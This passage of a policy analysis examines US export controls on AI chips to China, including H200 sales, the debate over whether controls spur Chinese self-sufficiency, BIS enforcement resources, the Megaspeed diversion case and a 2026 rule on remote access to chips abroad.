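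Beijing then blocked the imports. By mid-May the Commerce Department had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China's Ministry of Commerce had reportedly held up the sales over security concerns, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. Girishankar's colleagues wrote on May 20 that, reportedly, no H200s had reached China. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said after the Trump–Xi summit that month that chip controls had not been on the agenda. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) takes this as a sign that Beijing now cares more about self-reliance than about getting the controls eased, even where Chinese products are still inferior.

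With no chips delivered by May, nobody could check whether orders for Huawei had fallen. But Beijing's refusal is evidence too. If it blocked the H200 to protect Huawei's orders, then Huang is right that American chips compete with Chinese ones. The trouble for his argument is that Beijing decides how many to let in. It could admit enough H200s to relieve the worst shortages and still reserve plenty of orders for domestic suppliers, in which case the sales would add to China's computing power without slowing its drive for self-sufficiency. (The security concerns may also be real, or Beijing may have been holding out for better chips.)

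IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that the maximum sales allowed under the rules would raise China's total processing power to more than three and a half times its projected 2026 level. Just 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much processing power as xAI's Colossus 2 data centre had in March. By allowing such sales, Washington would give up much of its lead in exchange for a slowdown that Beijing can prevent.

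Opinion in Washington seems to have moved the same way. Emily Harding of CSIS said in November that some policymakers felt misled by the claim that chip sales would hold back China's industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026). Girishankar has no recorded position on the H200. His newsletter after the January decision, CSIS's *America's Technology Long Game* (2026), is about tariffs, allies and *Tech Edge*, and mentions the chip only in a listing for a colleague's podcast.

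### Allen and his critics

That colleague was Gregory Allen, CSIS's best-known analyst of the controls. He identified their main aims as cutting off China's supply of high-end AI chips, stopping China from designing and making its own, and denying it the Western components it would need to build chipmaking machines. The case for the controls is that these barriers reinforce each other. A shortage of chips matters more if China can't make replacements, and SMIC's difficulties suggest it can't yet make nearly enough.

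Allen also disputes that the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency. He argued in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that Beijing's support for its toolmakers began before the controls.

Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell reasonably reply that, until recently, Beijing spent mostly on manufacturing and assumed it would keep its access to Western technology. It has since put huge resources into its own chip research. Losing a supplier can make an old ambition much more urgent. They expect Chinese firms to sell products that are "nearly as good" and use the revenue to develop better ones, until the United States has little left to withhold. They call the controls "at best a short-term palliative" and want much more public money for research and engineers.

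They also cite DeepSeek, whose R1 model roughly matched leading American models in January 2025 with fewer resources. This point is weaker than it looked at the time, because DeepSeek released R1 openly and American companies could study it and use what they learned on far more chips.

The dispute over causes matters a great deal for the value of the controls, and Rhodium's scenarios show how much. The softer approach lets Chinese firms rent computing power through large US cloud companies. The stricter one closes off remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives US computing power in 2030 as a multiple of what Chinese firms could use.

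| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Softer | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 17 times | 5 times |

If US policy has no effect on Chinese production, the comparison is within a column, and stricter controls give the US a much larger lead. If the critics are completely right, strict controls cause fast growth in Chinese production and softer ones would have kept it slow. The comparison is then between the bottom right and top left cells, and the US lead in 2030 is roughly five times in both. Strict controls would also have produced a wider lead in the meantime, at twelve times in 2027 compared with seven. Softer controls could still be the better policy if China's growth after 2030 were much faster, or if strict controls seriously damaged US research.

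People also disagree about how much a temporary lead is worth. Rhodium describes a camp, including the AI company Anthropic, that expects AI systems to do more and more of the work of building their successors, and believes that whoever leads when this happens may stay ahead. For this camp, even a few years' delay could be decisive. Huang and others expect AI to develop more gradually, which makes a delay less valuable and a self-sufficient Chinese industry more worrying.

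In his texts, Girishankar's position is somewhere between Allen's and the critics'. He agrees with Allen that the early controls reduced China's access to chips. He is closer to Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell in describing Beijing's industrial policies as a response to the controls and in seeing out-innovating China as the most important long-term path. The line in CSIS's *The Tech Edge* about what controls cannot substitute for closely resembles one in their 2025 article. *The Tech Edge* lists Shivakumar, but not Allen, among its fourteen authors, so the line may be as much Shivakumar's as Girishankar's.

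His later output adds little on chips. He joined two panels on the Trump–Xi summit on May 20, and the notice for CSIS's *EST Rapid Roundup* (2026) on trade lists export controls among the topics but doesn't show what he argued. In June he told CSIS readers that Beijing had come out of the summit "projecting confidence" and that its innovation was accelerating, without linking either to the controls. His August newsletter is titled *The Limits of Control*, which might suggest growing doubt but doesn't establish that he changed his mind about chips.

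## Enforcement gaps and the remedies he supports

Girishankar's recorded view on enforcing the chip rules consists of two sentences in his 2024 essay for CSIS. He noted that two colleagues, Gregory Allen and Barath Harithas, had stressed the need to build up the Commerce Department and related agencies, but added that this alone "will not be enough". In his view, the United States would also have to work with allies on a technology alliance to succeed the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Russia is a member and the group decides by consensus, which makes it hard to agree on controls aimed at Russia or its partners.

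He doesn't explain how allies would help catch smugglers, but BIS can demand records from an American exporter, whereas it needs the help of local customs officers and police once a chip is in a warehouse in Malaysia. His only explicit example of goods leaking through third countries is Russia. On China, he wrote only that Beijing was trying to "circumvent" US controls. Applying his view to AI chips is therefore a natural reading, but it goes a little beyond what he wrote.

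### Allen and Harithas on enforcement

Allen argues in CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* that BIS is far too small. In October 2024 it had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to enforce controls on hundreds of categories of technology, against smugglers supplying Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China. The news site The Information had found at least eight Chinese networks smuggling AI chips, each with transactions worth more than $100 million. Those transactions total at least $800 million, or four times BIS's entire budget.

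Smugglers' profits are a better measure than their revenue of the money they have available to evade the rules. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that the profits from just three smuggling cases in 2024 exceeded BIS's annual enforcement budget. Allen wanted BIS to have more money, more agents, more skilled staff and better software for analysing data. He also wanted the intelligence agencies to help, as they had during the Cold War.

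In CSIS's *From Reaction to Strategy*, Harithas recommends that BIS, given its small size, concentrate on chipmaking equipment, which is much harder to smuggle than chips. By his figures, one freight box holds 609 of Nvidia's leading chips at about $40,000 each, or around $24 million in total. Nvidia shipped over a million such chips in 2023, while ASML sold 53 of its most advanced lithography machines, each of which takes 250 crates to move. He thinks chip controls can at best raise China's costs in the short run, while equipment controls can hold back its own production.

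That probably understates the value of chip enforcement. Stopping smuggling and remote access is part of the stricter policy that Rhodium Group expects to widen the US lead in computing power. Anyone who thinks the next few years of AI development will be decisive would want BIS to enforce the chip controls as well.

For chips, Harithas would move from blacklists to pre-approval. A smuggler whose company lands on a blacklist can register another company, and BIS has to find it all over again. Under pre-approval, the new company couldn't trade until it had passed a check. Harithas proposes three parts:

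- Certification of trusted sellers when a buyer first procures the goods.
- Digital waybills, which are harder to forge than paper shipping documents.
- Approved shippers, who would have to tell BIS about any consignment that did not arrive within a set time.

Girishankar's summary fits Allen better than Harithas, who mainly wants BIS to work differently. Girishankar introduced the two essays, but that doesn't commit him to their details, and he has not endorsed pre-approval. *Tech Edge*, the 2026 report he co-signed, comes closer to Harithas's other proposal because it recommends targeted controls on precision technologies such as lithography machines. Both colleagues share his view that the United States can't enforce the controls alone.

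### BIS's budget and staff

Girishankar spoke briefly about BIS's work when he introduced Alan Estevez, then the under secretary of commerce in charge of it, at a CSIS event in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The transcript, *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, is dated January 14, 2024, but Estevez said at the event that the AI Diffusion Rule had come out the day before, and that rule was released in January 2025.

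Girishankar called Estevez a former colleague and credited him with overseeing a "meaningful and significant evolution of export controls". He praised the team for working tirelessly, often out of public view. He did not mention budgets or staffing, and left Allen to conduct the interview.

The claims about resources come from Estevez, who said that BIS's budget had been essentially flat since 2010, apart from money for a new office that reviews foreign technology such as Chinese car software. Over the same period, he said, licensing work had at least doubled and the applications had become more complex. His staff had to search by hand to find out which licences BIS had granted to a company on the Entity List. He wanted a new computer system, more agents and licensing officers, and software for tracing supply chains. Estevez was about to leave, so he probably had less reason than most agency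 heads to ask for more money, and the manual search is a specific failing that more money could fix.

Allen also asked Estevez about fines, which seemed to be a tiny fraction of the illegal sales. If so, a company could treat them as a cost of doing business. Estevez replied that the law caps the fines BIS can impose, and he defended a $300 million settlement with the hard-drive maker Seagate as a good result.

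The Trump administration has since requested $313 million for BIS for fiscal 2026, according to IAPS, which is more than 50 percent above Allen's figure. In February 2026, BIS's assistant secretary David Peters cited a proposed 123 percent increase, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026). That increase would bring Allen's figure to about $440 million, so Peters was probably referring to only part of the budget, perhaps enforcement. Both numbers are requests, so they don't establish how much BIS received or how many people it now employs.

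Prosecutors have also brought more cases. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said jointly on November 16 that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the current administration, over alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. The departments also claimed an eighteen-fold increase in export control penalties compared with the Biden administration. These are their own figures, and a few large settlements can account for most of such a rise, but the increase partly addresses Allen's complaint about fines.

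It's much less clear that smuggling has fallen. News reports collected by CNAS put the number of AI chips smuggled in 2024 between tens of thousands and hundreds of thousands. That range is so wide that even a large drop would be hard to detect.

The title of Girishankar's *Foreign Affairs* article "America Needs Economic Warriors" (December 2025) suggests an interest in who does this work, but neither it nor the title of his podcast episode "AI and Economic Security" (November 13, 2026) shows his position on chip enforcement. The article predates the enforcement measures of 2026, and the podcast came out three days before the most important of them.

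### Subsidiaries and Megaspeed

A Chinese company that can't import chips can try to buy them through a subsidiary in another country. In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department reminded sellers that the chip rules already covered such purchases. The guidance is little help if the customer hides its owner, or if a company without a Chinese parent buys the chips and passes them on.

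US officials suspect that something like this happened at Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. Megaspeed began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), and has hired a US law firm to inventory its chips.

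The Departments of Commerce and Justice give this account of the investigation. Commerce spotted suspicious activity through its own monitoring and opened a case in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement inspected Megaspeed. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

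BIS didn't add Megaspeed to the Entity List until November 23, 2026, 17 months after the inspection. It listed six related firms at the same time, including a Singapore company owned by Alibaba that had a financial arrangement with one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny points out in *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

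Critics blame the delay on Nvidia's influence. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and then held up the listing for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it. Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia's contacts affected the case, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026). Most of this account comes from unnamed officials, and Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", as Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) records. Prosecutors had announced no charges by December 1.

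The case supports part of Girishankar's view, since BIS needed Singapore's help to inspect the company. But BIS had found Megaspeed with roughly the resources that Allen called inadequate, and it got the foreign cooperation that Girishankar asked for. The listing still took 17 months. If the reports about Nvidia are right, officials delayed because they were unwilling to act against a major customer of a powerful US company, and neither a larger budget nor closer allies would change that. There are more innocent explanations. The listing may have seemed less urgent once Nvidia had stopped selling, and prosecutors may have wanted time to build their case. More investigators might have shortened that time.

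Megaspeed is also a problem for Harithas's proposal. The company describes itself on its website as an Nvidia Cloud Partner, so it could plausibly have passed an early round of pre-approval. Pre-approval would work only as well as the checks behind it, and BIS lacks the investigators those checks require.

### Renting chips abroad

The Chip Security Act, which was before Congress in April 2026, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*. These checks could reveal that someone had moved a server from Singapore to Shenzhen, but they would not reveal that a Chinese developer was renting it over the internet while it remained in Singapore.

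BIS went after this gap with a rule that it released on November 16, 2026 and put into effect three days later. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, or with a parent there. (The rule treats Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes the same way.) "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of them:

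12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

That is enough for much ordinary business use but far too little to train a leading model. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work among several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips. Centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempted recommendation systems for online shops and social media, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

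BIS also targeted physical smuggling. Morrison Foerster explains that, under the same rule, exporters must get a licence before sending advanced chips to Brazil, Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia. Exporters can file reports instead if the customer is headquartered in the United States.

The rule leaves much of the investigating to companies. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including on indirect ownership. This saves BIS some staff time, but a customer that can hide its Chinese parent from BIS can probably hide it from a cloud company too. BIS will also have to process licences for five more countries and for data centres around the world. If its staff was already overstretched, as Estevez claimed,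 the rule strengthens Allen's case for a bigger agency.

The law firm Morrison Foerster raises a different objection, calling some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier rental deals "contestable", which matters to operators who believed those deals were lawful. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen such a case before. If other departments now write the most important chip rules, expertise inside BIS will matter less than Allen and Girishankar assumed in 2024.

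Girishankar has no recorded position on the rule. CSIS published its November 18 response under his colleague Kurland's name. By the standard of the 2024 essay, the rule improves enforcement but places heavy demands on partners with little in return. Singapore had helped inspect Megaspeed, and exporters now need a licence to send it chips. Commerce has also threatened import restrictions and further licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion. Girishankar argued earlier in 2026 that this kind of pressure was driving partners away. But a government that wants Nvidia chips for its own data centres has a strong reason to police them, and the threat of losing supply may work where diplomacy hasn't.
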